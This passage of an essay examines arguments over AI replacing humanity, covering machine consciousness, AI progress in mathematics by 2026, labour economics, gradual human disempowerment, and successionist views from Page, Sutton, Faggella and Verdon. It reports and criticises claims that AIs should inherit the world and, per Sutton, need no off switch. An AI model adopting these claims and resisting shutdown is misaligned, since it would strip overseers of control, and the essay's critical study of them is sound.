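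The doubt is more serious for Shiller, whose successors would replace humans who could have gone on living. In the example with 20 billion machines, replacement triples total well-being if the machines are conscious and reduces it to nothing if they are not. Someone who simply multiplied value by probability would favour replacement once the chance of consciousness rose above one in three, and would thereby accept a risk of almost two in three that nobody left on the planet could feel anything. People could instead build a few machines, carry on having children, and wait for better evidence. If they later decided that the machines were conscious, they would have lost only some time, but nobody could undo the replacement of humanity by machines that turned out not to be conscious.

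### Could machines be some of us?

People who talk about machines replacing "us" assume that the machines would be somebody else. In *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks*, Sauchelli finds that whether this is true depends on what kind of thing a person is.

According to *animalism*, each of us is a living human organism, so no machine without a biological body could be one of us. According to the *psychological approach*, each of us is a mind, which might in principle outlast the organism. Sauchelli imagines that the environment suddenly deteriorates and people survive by replacing everything except their brains and nerves with artificial parts. An animalist has to call this extinction, even if everyone wakes from the operation with the same memories. Many people would disagree, and Sauchelli thinks they should prefer the psychological approach.

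Someone who takes that approach must still say what minds require. If consciousness depends only on how a system works, a superintelligent machine might be one of us, perhaps an exceptionally gifted one. If consciousness needs living tissue, only machines containing the right kind could be. Sauchelli is not yet convinced that the relevant kind of consciousness is possible in digital form, so he doubts that any current AI system could be one of us. He adds that such systems might still deserve moral consideration, as many animals do.

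Sauchelli also disagrees with Finneron-Burns (2024), who argues in *‘Humanity’* that humanity consists of "human bodies with reason, culture, and flourishing". She includes bodies because people may care that humans are the ones who continue. Sauchelli wants a stronger reason why this should matter. But people often have reason to protect what they care about without having to prove that it should matter. For example, a grandmother who hopes her family will continue does not need to show that it is better than the neighbours'.

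The definition of "humanity" can also hide a disagreement. Torres points out that the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the word for all intelligent life that originates on Earth. By that definition, a superintelligent machine could kill every member of *Homo sapiens* without causing human extinction. Two people may therefore both say they want to prevent extinction while one of them hopes to see the species replaced. Under either definition, the machine would have killed eight billion people. Counting it as human would not necessarily mean that any of them lived on in it, just as one person does not live on in a stranger.

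### Connected wellbeing and social ties

In *Eigenism* (2026), the American AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks tries to make who counts as "us" a matter of degree instead of a yes-or-no question. He describes a person or an AI as a pattern of information that includes memories, values and relationships. Other beings can carry parts of that pattern. He proposes that a rational agent should weight each being's wellbeing (*w*) by how much of the agent's pattern it carries (*c*) and try to maximise the total, Σ*c·w*. An egoist gives himself a *c* of 1 and everyone else 0, while a utilitarian gives everyone 1. Hendrycks thinks the right values of *c* lie in between.

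To calculate *c*, he divides the credit for each piece of information equally among all the beings that carry it. Suppose Maria's pattern has ten pieces of equal size. Four are known only to her, two are memories she shares with her husband, and four are common knowledge among a million people. Her *c* is about 0.5, from the four private pieces and half of the two shared memories. Her husband's is about 0.1. The million people share the remaining 0.4, which is almost nothing each.

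Hendrycks uses this method to resist what he calls "the temptation of replacement". If digital minds are cheaper to run and easier to keep happy, a utilitarian may have to conclude that trillions of them should replace humans. In his system, a huge number of similar machines adds very little value. If everyone in Maria's world has a wellbeing of 10, her total is 10. If they are all replaced with machines that are just as happy but have only the four pieces of common knowledge, her total falls to 4. It stays at 4 whether there are a thousand machines or a trillion, because they divide the same credit.

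The formula does not protect people from being replaced by machines that are much happier than they are. If each machine has a wellbeing of more than 25, Maria's total rises above 10 and replacement becomes the better outcome. Hendrycks imagines a mayor of Chicago who could sell the city's parks to buy a supercomputer that feels bliss thousands of times more intense than any human's. He says this would betray the city, since the computer has no connection to it. But a computer trained on the city's archives would have some connection, and if its bliss were intense enough, it could outweigh the loss of the parks even if that connection were small. Hendrycks could avoid this by leaving common knowledge out of the pattern, but then strangers who shared only common knowledge with Maria would not count either, and he wants their suffering to matter.

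Hendrycks also answers the charge of bias. He argues that a father who saves his own child from a fire instead of two strangers has an accurate idea of how far his own self extends, because the child carries so much of his pattern. This explains why people favour their families, but it may justify too much. A nationalist could say that his compatriots carry more of his pattern than foreigners do, and the same formula would justify favouring them. People would still need some way to tell which ties deserve extra weight.

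Hendrycks is open to including machines eventually. He thinks new minds should come to matter by taking on particular roles and forming lasting relationships, and that AI systems should not have much autonomy until society has assimilated them. He also thinks developers should give them a long, private history with particular people. An AI that treats millions of users alike would lose nothing of itself by destroying one of them, whereas one that had worked with the same man for twenty years would protect him as part of itself.

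This might make an AI loyal to its companion without making it care about humanity, which would be dangerous if the companion were a tyrant. Copying the AI would also weaken this loyalty. If only the man and one AI remember their years together, he has half the credit for each memory. If a hundred copies of the AI had the same memories, his share would fall to 1/101, and the AI would have much less reason to protect him.

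## Will humans still be needed? Predictions and results up to 2026

Machines could take over humanity's leading role without anyone deciding that they should, so people also need to forecast how much will still depend on humans. Events can depend on people's work or on their decisions. A harvest, for example, depends on the pickers' work and on the landowner's choice of what to plant, though the pickers may have no say in that choice and the landowner may do none of the work.

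### Abilities once reserved for humans

In his *Discourse on the Method* (1637), the French philosopher René Descartes gave two tests that would always expose a machine built to look human. First, it could never arrange words to answer whatever people said to it, as even the dullest human can, though it might cry out that it was hurt when touched in a certain place. Second, it would be bound to fail at some tasks, even if it did others better than any human. Descartes thought that reason works in every situation, whereas a machine would need a separate mechanism for each.

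Chatbots have passed the first test. In an experiment that Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen published in 2025, people exchanged messages with a human and a chatbot for five minutes and then judged which was which. When GPT-4.5 was instructed to play a particular character, they judged it to be the human 73% of the time. The second test is harder to pass, because a single lasting failure is enough to show that something is a machine. *When AI Does the Work* (Nikolova, Milanova and Wang, 2026) mentions that models able to win gold medals in mathematics competitions cannot reliably tell the time. But Descartes's argument requires that machines always have some such failure, and a weakness in current models is poor evidence that they will.

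In 1843, the English mathematician Ada Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never built, had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. She was describing one machine, and she also suggested that it might compose elaborate music. Turing replied that machines often took him by surprise, but this is a weak answer, since a programmer's own mistakes can surprise him too. A better answer is that modern systems learn from examples and trial and error, and do many things their makers could not have told them how to do.

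In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that no program would beat everyone at chess unless it had general intelligence, and that such a program might get bored with chess and prefer to talk about poetry. In 1996 IBM's Deep Blue, which could only play chess, won a game against the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Hofstadter told The New York Times that year that he used to think chess required thought and now realised that it didn't. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in a match in 1997. In 2023 Hofstadter said in an interview that recent AI had undermined some of his core beliefs. He feared that machines would soon be as incomprehensible to humans as humans are to cockroaches.

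After Deep Blue's victory, the astrophysicist Piet Hut said that it might take a hundred years or more for a computer to beat humans at the board game Go. Nineteen years later, in 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, by four games to one.

Enthusiasts have made wrong predictions about AI, as sceptics have. The economist Herbert Simon predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. In 2016 Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because AI would do better than them within five years. The New York Times reported in 2025 that the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, had 55% more radiologists than when he said it. Some forecasters did well. The mathematician Timothy Gowers predicted in 2000 that computers would bring mathematics a golden age by taking over the boring work, according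 to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* (2026). He added that the golden age probably wouldn't last, because during the following century computers would learn to prove theorems well enough to transform the subject.

Hofstadter wrongly assumed that a machine could not master one human ability without having the rest. Enthusiasts make the same assumption when they infer from one success that a machine can do everything else. In *Grant Sanderson*, Patel recalls asking Sanderson, who makes popular films about mathematics, whether an AI that won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad would be able to do anything a human can. Sanderson correctly expected it to be one more benchmark.

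### Mathematics in 2026

In January 2026 Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, told the research group Epoch AI that current models were at about the level of contest problems. Alberto points out in *The Month AI Conquered Math* (2026) that this assessment was out of date by May, when an OpenAI model disproved a 1946 conjecture about distances between points.

The Riemann hypothesis was proved just as suddenly. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, a certain function equals zero only at points on a single line. If true, this limits how far the distribution of prime numbers can deviate from the pattern mathematicians expect. In August 2026 a research version of Claude tried to prove the hypothesis and failed, though it made progress on a related problem, which Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities*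 (2026) describes. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* judged that the hypothesis was no closer to a solution than it had been a week earlier. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had produced with Claude.

The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that specialists confirmed the proof the next day, and that Alpöge does not yet understand all of it himself. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* reports that others soon cut it to 300,000 lines, and that Fields medallists have begun to understand it.

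Alpöge still did some of the work. He spent about six weeks steering Claude towards certain approaches, and says that it far surpassed him in the final stages. The results that OpenAI released on 6 October involved hardly any human guidance. The company gave its agents about 4,000 open problems, and Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reports that they solved at least 372, or about one in eleven. Each solution took three hours of computing on average. Zvi (2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, adds that most solutions came from a single prompt. People still supplied the problems and the centuries of mathematics that the model learned from.

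One of the October results, a proof of a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, bears on Lovelace's remark. Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, says in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* that this proof draws on many ideas that people had toyed with but never put together. Much human originality also comes from combining existing ideas. At first glance, Keating found the ideas in the proof of the full hypothesis "completely different".

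*Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a December 2026 LessWrong post by djbinder, ranked open problems by how often mathematicians' papers mention them. Of the top hundred, 32 had been settled in the previous six months. That is more than from 1992 to 2025 combined, and the earlier record for a whole year was four. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the human results of the past decade, contrary to some people's suspicion that AI mostly finds counterexamples, which can be easier than proving that something always holds. The ranking measures how much mathematicians discuss a problem, which is only a rough guide to how hard or important it is. Even so, forecasts that mathematics would always need humans to settle its great problems were wrong.

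### Did the mathematicians move the goal?

On 11 September, three days after OpenAI announced that its agents had solved a famous problem about the flow of fluids, 25 winners of the Fields Medal published a joint statement. The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field* (2026) quotes their view that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for the primary goal of understanding. The timing invites suspicion that they played down problem-solving because machines had begun to succeed at it.

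Long before machines threatened mathematicians' work, the Fields medallist William Thurston argued in a 1994 article that their job is to advance human understanding of mathematics. His example was the theorem that four colours are enough for any map, which two mathematicians had proved in 1976 with the help of a computer. Thurston thought that few people seriously doubted the theorem, and that the proof caused controversy because people wanted to understand why it was true. A mathematician who cites Thurston reported in Boston Review that nine out of ten grant proposals from one department used the word "understand" in their abstracts.

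Other statements came before the medallists' but are weaker evidence, because AI was already solving open problems when they were made. In comments that Leiden University (2026) published in June, Peter Scholze, another medallist, called human understanding the goal of research. In August, *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Collas, 2026) described theorems as the "residue" of mathematical work and understanding as its product.

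Some mathematicians say their field rewards results more than understanding. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), the mathematician M. Levent Doğan agrees that understanding is the goal, but objects that universities have always judged people by their lists of publications. He finds it strange to reward output for decades and then blame machines for being good at it. A professor who has been a mathematician for 45 years writes in CNA's *From solving to ‘digesting’* (2026) that over the past century the field came to attach more prestige to proof than to understanding. When OpenAI released its weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, the mathematician Alex Kontorovich said that a human who had done it would have earned an instant Fields Medal.

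These facts fit together if solving problems used to be a good proxy for understanding. A person who solved a famous problem nearly always understood the solution, and usually had to invent new methods to find it. Rewarding solutions therefore rewarded understanding. Even failed attempts could be instructive. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, recalls that when he was about eleven he tried and failed to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, but discovered a general rule about the differences between successive powers. AI has broken the connection between solving and understanding, since Alpöge could release a correct proof that he did not fully understand. The medallists were stating the old goal of understanding, and they gave up problem solving as a measure of it, although that measure had served them well.

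Their statement gives little support to the forecast that mathematics will go on needing people, because if the goal is *human* understanding, humans are necessary by definition. De Toffoli and Duede (2026) argue in *After Math* that an answer becomes a solution only when it comes with a proof that people can understand and use. A machine might write that proof too, but De Toffoli and Duede reply that mathematicians also invent concepts, ask new questions and educate one another. Machines may learn to do much of this as well, although nobody else can understand something on a student's behalf.

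Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind, the other contributor to Proofs and Prompts, says understanding is in some sense a luxury. He points out that mathematicians already rely on theorems they have not fully understood. An engineer who uses a theorem to design a scanner needs it to be true but may not care whether anyone understands the proof.

### What people still do better

People still have a clear lead in work outside mathematics, which is often harder to check. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own research and graded the results by hand. No model met Epoch AI's standard for its employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two score about the same on Epoch AI's index of benchmarks. The models tended to reuse existing ideas and stick with their first attempt,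 and they struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by humans, so it is risky to rely on them to check their own work. However, two versions of Claude matched a contractor at analysing a data centre.

One small organisation ran this test and its own staff set the standard, but the test is closer to an actual job than most benchmarks are. Models have also fallen short in parts of physics. Defector reports that a researcher at OpenAI used 400 million tokens, the fragments of text that models process, without arriving at a realistic quantum theory of gravity. Physicists must also test their theories by experiment, which reasoning cannot replace, though machines might one day run the experiments.

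Most work still goes on without AI. Nikolova and colleagues cite a survey from early 2026 in which 43% of American workers used generative AI in their jobs, but it accounted for only 5.2% of all working hours. These figures measure adoption, which can lag well behind what the technology can do.

Nobody can safely project these findings far ahead, since Litt's careful assessment of mathematics held up for only about four months. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in July 2026 and then joined OpenAI's safety team, said in Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* that AI would very shortly be "robustly superhuman" at what professional mathematicians currently do. Many of the 20 or so others interviewed expected AI to keep complementing mathematicians. Rapid progress makes Tsimerman's forecast credible for mathematics, but it does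 not show that machines will overtake people at everything, let alone support Richard Sutton's claim that succession is inevitable.

### How people respond to capable machines

Hofstadter's book includes a joke by the computer scientist Larry Tesler that AI is whatever hasn't been done yet. Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin (2023) looked for something similar in how people think about humanity, in five studies with 5,111 participants. They sorted human traits into those that people think AI shares, such as logic and language, and those that people think it lacks, such as having beliefs or a personality. Participants who read an article about advances in AI rated the traits AI is thought to lack as more essential to being human than did participants who read about trees. Santoro and Monin call this the "AI Effect", and in their last study mentioning advances in AI was enough to produce it.

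In their summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Santoro and Monin report that participants did not rate the shared traits as any less essential. The participants therefore don't seem to have moved the goalposts to protect their pride, which would have been a more active version of the "heads in the sand" attitude that Turing mocked. They still considered logic part of being human, whereas Hofstadter decided that chess did not need thought after all. Someone who learns that two things have more in common than she thought may also sensibly pay more attention to the remaining differences. The participants were rating what is essential to humans, so their answers don't show that they expected humans to stay in charge. They also took part before ChatGPT became widely known, and people who use chatbots every day might react differently.

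Other experiments suggest that human-like machines can lower people's opinion of one another. *AI-induced dehumanization* (Kim and McGill, 2024) reports five main studies of machines that seem to understand and express emotions. People attributed more of a mind to these machines, though less than a human has. They put machines and humans in roughly the same category, then saw actual people as less human and became more willing to accept inconsiderate treatment of employees. The effect was weaker when a machine seemed clever but unemotional. It reversed when a machine had abilities no human could have, because people then contrasted the machine with humans.

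The two results are compatible because The AI Effect concerns which traits people think define humanity, while Kim and McGill measured how much humanity people see in others. A hotel guest could believe more firmly than before that feelings make us human, yet credit the receptionist with fewer feelings after chatting to a sympathetic robot. If both hold, a high opinion of humanity as a whole may do little to protect individual people.

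Nikolova and colleagues tested whether AI changes how people feel about their own contribution. They asked 1,511 Americans and 2,117 Dutch people to rate the same three slogans encouraging the public to drink more water. Some participants read that a human professional had written the slogans, and others that an AI had. The AI group found the task less meaningful, but the difference was very small, at 0.07 of a standard deviation. They were also less likely to offer a slogan of their own. Roughly 26% of all participants offered one, and crediting the slogans to AI lowered the figure by 3.4 percentage points, or 13%.

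The participants rated the same slogans as worse when they thought a machine had written them, so they didn't hold back out of admiration for the AI's work. The lower ratings should have given them more reason to improve on the slogans. Perhaps the campaign seemed less worth the effort if its organisers had left the writing to a machine. The evidence that AI discourages people is still limited, though. The drop in effort came mainly from the Dutch participants, and Nikolova and colleagues mention an earlier study by Abel and Johnson in which an AI label made people put more effort into a follow-up task.

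A forecast that humans won't be needed could partly come true if it discourages people from staying in their field. The Algorithmic Bridge's *New Survey* describes an MIT survey of 268 early-career mathematicians in October 2026. About 70% thought they had become less likely to continue in the field since mid-July, and 9% thought they had become more likely. If many of them leave, fewer people will be able to understand what the machines produce, whether or not the machines could have done the mathematics without them.

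### Something to trade, but not always enough

Economists often answer fears of mass unemployment with the principle of comparative advantage. Under this principle, two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything, provided that each specialises in work for which it gives up less than the other would. For example, even if a machine outperforms a worker at both translating pages and checking invoices, there can still be gains from dividing the tasks between them.

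| | Pages translated in an hour | Or invoices checked in an hour | Pages given up per invoice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 100 | 20 | 5 |
| Rosa | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |

The machine's owner gives up five translated pages for every invoice the machine checks, while Rosa gives up only half a page. Suppose they trade one invoice for four pages. In an hour, Rosa checks two invoices and receives eight pages, when she could have translated only one herself. The owner gives up eight pages instead of the ten he would lose if the machine checked those invoices. Both are better off, so Rosa still has something to sell.

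The principle does not determine how much Rosa will earn. The machine could check her hourly output of two invoices in a tenth of an hour, so nobody will pay her more per hour than the price of a tenth of an hour of machine time. If a machine costs $200 an hour to rent, she can earn up to $20 an hour, or $160 in an eight-hour day. If companies build so many machines that the rent falls to $20, she can earn at most $2 an hour, or $16 a day. Her comparative advantage is the same, but if she needs $40 a day to live on, she can no longer support herself.

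Cheap machines would also make many goods cheaper. If all of Rosa's living costs fell tenfold along with her wage, she would be no worse off. But machines cannot make more land, so housing may not get cheaper. If $25 of her $40 goes on housing and only the other $15 falls tenfold, she still needs $26.50 a day, well above the $16 she earns. Data centres also use land and energy, so their owners might push up the price of necessities. Whether Rosa can live on her wage therefore depends on how much of her cost of living comes from resources that stay scarce.

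In *We Won't Be Missed* (2025), the economist Pascual Restrepo works out what would happen in the long run if computers could do all economically valuable work. He distinguishes bottleneck work, which the economy needs in order to keep growing, from supplementary work, which it could do without. As computing power expanded, machines would end up doing all the bottleneck work, though people may keep some supplementary work. Wages would settle at the value of the computing power needed to replace the worker, and workers' share of all income would shrink towards zero.

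That share can shrink without anyone becoming poorer. If workers earn 60 in an economy of 100, they receive 60% of all income. If they still earn 60 when the economy has grown to 10,000, they receive 0.6%. This is why Restrepo says that people would not be missed. If half of them stopped working today, the economy would collapse, but in the future he describes, it would barely shrink. But he assumes that computers could do all valuable work, and Epoch AI's test results show that they can't yet.

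Some jobs may survive because customers want a human to do them. People still pay to watch chess grandmasters play one another, even though a phone can beat any of them. Work like this could give many people a living and a sense of purpose, but the rest of the economy would not depend on it.

Horses show what can happen to workers who are no longer worth keeping. The United States had more than 25 million horses and mules around 1920 and about 3 million by 1960. They could still pull ploughs as well as before, but tractors had made their work worth less than their feed. Unlike horses, people can own shares in the machines, or elect a government that taxes the owners and pays everyone an income. Whether that protects them depends on whether they keep their political power.

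### Being needed and being in charge

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose this power even if no machine tried to seize it. In their view, economies and governments serve human interests partly because they need human participation. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. As AI takes over these roles, refusing has less effect, and institutions have less reason to serve people's interests.

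Competition drives the process, because a company that keeps humans in charge of decisions that AI makes faster and better may lose business to one that doesn't, and a government may fear falling behind its rivals. Each step can look sensible to the person who takes it. When humans lose influence in one area, they also become more likely to lose it in another, because companies that earn vast sums without workers can spend some of the money on lobbying, and AI-written news and entertainment can change what voters ask for. Kulveit and colleagues think that humans could permanently lose their influence over institutions, and might not even be able to secure what they need to survive.

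They compare this to states funded by oil, whose governments have less need to tax their citizens and so less reason to listen to them. The comparison is suggestive, but oil-rich Norway was already a democracy when it found its oil and has remained one. Strong institutions may therefore be able to outlast the dependence on citizens that helped create them.

Pensioners are another counterexample. Few work, yet many governments treat them generously. They can vote, and younger people love them and expect to grow old themselves. But the officials who pay their pensions and the judges who uphold their rights are human, and a government that wanted to use force against pensioners would have to find people willing to do it. If machines did all these jobs, pensioners' rights would depend on the machines' instructions and who could change them.

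People could stop being needed and still be in charge, like a landowner who doesn't work his own land. He keeps the land because other people enforce his title to it, and humans would need equally reliable protections. If Kulveit and colleagues are right about where political power comes from, people should secure those protections while companies and governments still depend on their work, because they will have much less to bargain with afterwards.

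## Successionists and humanists, 2015 to 2026

Some technologists think machines ought to have the world, so they would not want humanity to secure its position. This view, called successionism, used to interest only a few roboticists and novelists, but it now has supporters inside the companies that build AI. Its opponents mostly call themselves humanists, and they disagree about how to answer it.

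### Page, Musk and the boot loader

Elon Musk told the movement's best-known story under oath on 28 April 2026, in his lawsuit accusing OpenAI of betraying its charitable mission. *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026) reports his testimony about a 2015 meeting with Larry Page. In Musk's account, Page predicted that AI would bring utopia. Musk worried that Page wasn't taking the risks seriously, and Page called him a "specieist" for favouring humans over the digital life of the future. Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections* quotes a harsher exchange from the testimony, in which Musk asked what would happen if AI wiped out all humans and Page said that would be fine so long as AI survived. Musk told the court that OpenAI exists because Page called him a specieist.

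This account is Musk's own memory of a private conversation eleven years earlier, and it helped his case by presenting him as the founder who had wanted to protect humanity. OpenAI's lawyers told the jury that he had simply lost a power struggle and now ran a for-profit rival. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) calls the story "oft-told", and frequent retelling can make a memory more vivid without making it more accurate. Musk's explanation of why OpenAI exists is consistent with Greenwald's view that people remember the past as a drama with themselves in the lead.

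If Page did say it, he was borrowing Singer's charge and substituting machines for animals. But the view Musk attributes to Page does not follow from Singer's principle, which gives equal weight to similar interests. Under that principle, killing eight billion humans would be an enormous wrong, however well the machines were doing.

Musk's position has become unclear. In August 2014, according to Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man*, he tweeted that he hoped humans were not just the biological boot loader for something else. A boot loader is the small program that starts a computer and loads the main system, after which it has little left to do. On 5 October 2026, Musk wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) collects the reactions, including Gary Marcus's view that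 Musk was ready to replace humans with machines.

The post does not quite say that, since a boot loader can do its job and stay on the disk. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) describes Musk as recasting an old warning while keeping his concerns about safety. According to Gândul's *Elon Musk, teorii uluitoare despre extratereștri, roboți și Dumnezeu* (2026), he said on a podcast on 1 December that he wants a future in which humanity and AI both thrive. However, an interview early in the year left Zvi thinking that Musk would be content as long as the AIs were conscious and intelligent, as he wrote in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*. That would put Musk close to the view he says he found insane in Page.

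### Sutton's four steps

Richard Sutton won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for his work on reinforcement learning, in which machines learn by trial and error. In a 2025 interview with Patel, *Richard Sutton*, he argued that succession is inevitable:

1. No government or organisation controls humanity, and people don't agree about how the world should be run.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
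3. They won't stop at human-level intelligence, and will go on to reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

Sutton concludes that power will pass to AI or to augmented humans. Patel accepted all four steps, but they are less certain than Sutton suggests. Countries that agreed on little else still phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, although those chemicals had substitutes and giving them up was cheap. The fourth step is true of humans compared with chimpanzees, but not obviously of humans compared with one another, since professors seldom run countries. The uncertainty also accumulates across the steps. If each were 90% likely given the ones before it, the conclusion would be about 66% likely, which is alarming but far from inevitable.

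The phrase "augmented humans" also makes the conclusion much weaker. If the most intelligent beings in 2200 were our great-great-grandchildren with brain implants, many people would say humanity was still in charge.

Up to this point Sutton has only made a forecast. He then says he is trying to be realistic and wonders how we should feel about it. In his next answer he encourages people to "think positively" and says, "I think we should be proud." He argues that people have tried to understand their own minds for thousands of years, so working out intelligence would be a great success. He also sees it as a major transition in the history of the universe, in which dust made stars, stars made planets, planets gave rise to life, and life is now giving rise to designed beings. He says that humans, animals and plants are replicators, which can copy themselves without understanding how they work,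 while designed minds could understand and change themselves.

None of this follows from the four steps, and the reasons are weak on their own. The physicists who built the atomic bomb understood the nucleus, and some of them were horrified by the result. A transition can be major without being good, as when an asteroid killed the dinosaurs. Sutton seems to judge events from a cosmic standpoint by how much they change, whereas Kahane's cosmic standpoint takes in everything of value. The contrast between copying and design fits today's systems poorly, because engineers train these systems and often cannot explain what the systems have learned. Patel worries about giving power so quickly to "entities we don't fully understand".

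Sutton's last reason is that the world today is "pretty bad", so he is open to change. Patel replied that a Russian who was sick of the tsar would still have wanted to know what kind of change was coming before supporting it. He also pointed out that calling the machines part of humanity offers little reassurance, since the Nazis were human and nobody would be glad to hand the future to them.

Later in the interview Sutton says that change should be voluntary, not imposed on people. This is humane, but hard to reconcile with the four steps, because a change that people could refuse isn't inevitable.

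Sutton seemed less concerned with consent when the writer David A. Price interviewed him for an essay in The Wall Street Journal. According to Landymore's *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*, the essay called people with such views "cheerful apocalyptics". Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* quotes Sutton comparing AIs to children, whom nobody would want to fit with an off switch. When Price asked whether he would be at peace with AIs deciding to wipe out humanity, Sutton answered that he didn't think there was "anything sacred about human DNA", though few people who object to killing everyone do so for the sake of human DNA.

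*Who Are Your "Descendants"?* tries to make the comparison between AI and children literal. In the general theory of Darwinian selection, a descendant is any later thing that inherits a tendency to produce similar things, whether or not it has DNA. AI systems inherit human culture, so they count. Evolved creatures tend to be wary of rivals who live alongside them but indulgent towards descendants, and the essay recommends indulgence towards AI. The essay admits that, by this definition, a pebble set rolling by another pebble is also a descendant, but adds that such lineages soon end. But a machine can be both a descendant and a rival, like a king's son who wants the throne now, and kings have been right to worry about such sons. It is also odd to tell people to follow their evolved indulgence towards descendants when their preference for other humans is equally evolved.

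Someone can be resigned to the succession Sutton forecasts without sharing his cheerfulness about it. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes a man who builds AI at one of the big laboratories and expects a benevolent AI to rule everyone permanently. He said he would have preferred a different outcome, but superintelligence could no longer be stopped and AI rule was better than everybody dying. Teslo found this attitude common in San Francisco, but had been there for only three weeks.

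### Faggella's worthy successor

Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, defines a "worthy successor" as an AI so far beyond humans in ability and moral value that people would want it to determine the future in their place. It would have to be conscious and keep developing powers and kinds of value that do not exist yet. Faggella calls what it would carry forward "potentia". Shapiro (2026), who used to hold a similar view, takes this to mean something like "the spark of life". *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor* also attributes to Faggella the belief that humans have a duty to create a superior species and then step aside.

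Sigal Samuel heard Faggella make the case in September 2025 at an invitation-only symposium at the New York Academy of Sciences, and reported on it in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). Faggella argued that consciousness may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe, and that humanity is a torch carrying its flame. If AI could carry the flame much further, and experience bliss that no human could dream of, he thought we should let it.

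Faggella's torch image does not support the conclusion, because a torch that lights another torch keeps burning. He would have to add that the two cannot burn together, perhaps because they compete for fuel, as Shiller claimed about land and energy. But the universe has a great deal of these resources, and humans use very little of them.

The requirement of consciousness is a strength. It rules out the unconscious achievers that Erler found so bleak, and it should make Faggella more cautious than most of the industry, since nobody can yet tell a conscious machine from one that merely talks like one. The requirement of growth is weaker, because empires and tumours also grow. A mind could be conscious and keep acquiring new powers while being cruel to everyone it met, or miserable, so the test also needs a condition on what the powers are for.

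People from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended the symposium, along with members of think tanks that help shape American policy. Samuel could name only the keynote speakers. One of them, the former congressman Brad Carson, said that AI should be a tool for human flourishing, and Faggella told him that this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him. Over drinks afterwards, a biologist said he wanted AI to work out how best to merge with humans, and expected only a select group of people to make it through. A researcher from a major AI company said it would be all right if no humans survived, because the human spirit would live on in machines that had learned from human writing.

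An invitation-only meeting is evidence that such people exist, but not of how many of their colleagues agree with them. Some attendees, like Carson, had come to argue with them.

### Verdon and effective accelerationism

The physicist Guillaume Verdon founded effective accelerationism, or e/acc, in 2022 under the name Beff Jezos. Faggella wants the right successor, but Verdon wants people to build AI as fast as possible and trust the outcome. He calls e/acc a "meta-religion" and has written that it has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". Samuel reports in Vox that the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen listed e/acc thinkers among his "patron saints", and that Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator, invested in Verdon's company.

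Verdon bases his case on thermodynamics. In a passage quoted in *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, he starts from the physicist Jeremy England's theory of how life might arise, according to which matter with energy flowing through it can rearrange itself to capture more of that energy and turn it into entropy. Verdon infers that futures full of self-preserving matter that consumes a lot of energy are exponentially more probable than others, and he wants people to help this process along.

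If the process is that probable, it hardly needs help, and if it does need help, people may ask whether they should give it. Turning stored energy into entropy is not reason enough, since forest fires do this very well and nobody thinks that justifies starting one. Goldstein used the same physics to give the opposite advice, because she thinks good projects are the ones that resist entropy. Since the two thinkers drew opposite moral conclusions from the same physical law, those conclusions probably rest on something other than the law.

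### Replaced by machines, or turned into them

Some people look forward to a posthuman future without being successionists. Transhumanists want to improve humans with technology, perhaps until humans become digital minds themselves. In 2017, according to The Nation's *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman wrote that humans could either be a biological bootloader and fade away or work out how to merge with the machines. In May 2026 he wrote that OpenAI wanted to build tools to elevate people, "not entities to replace them".

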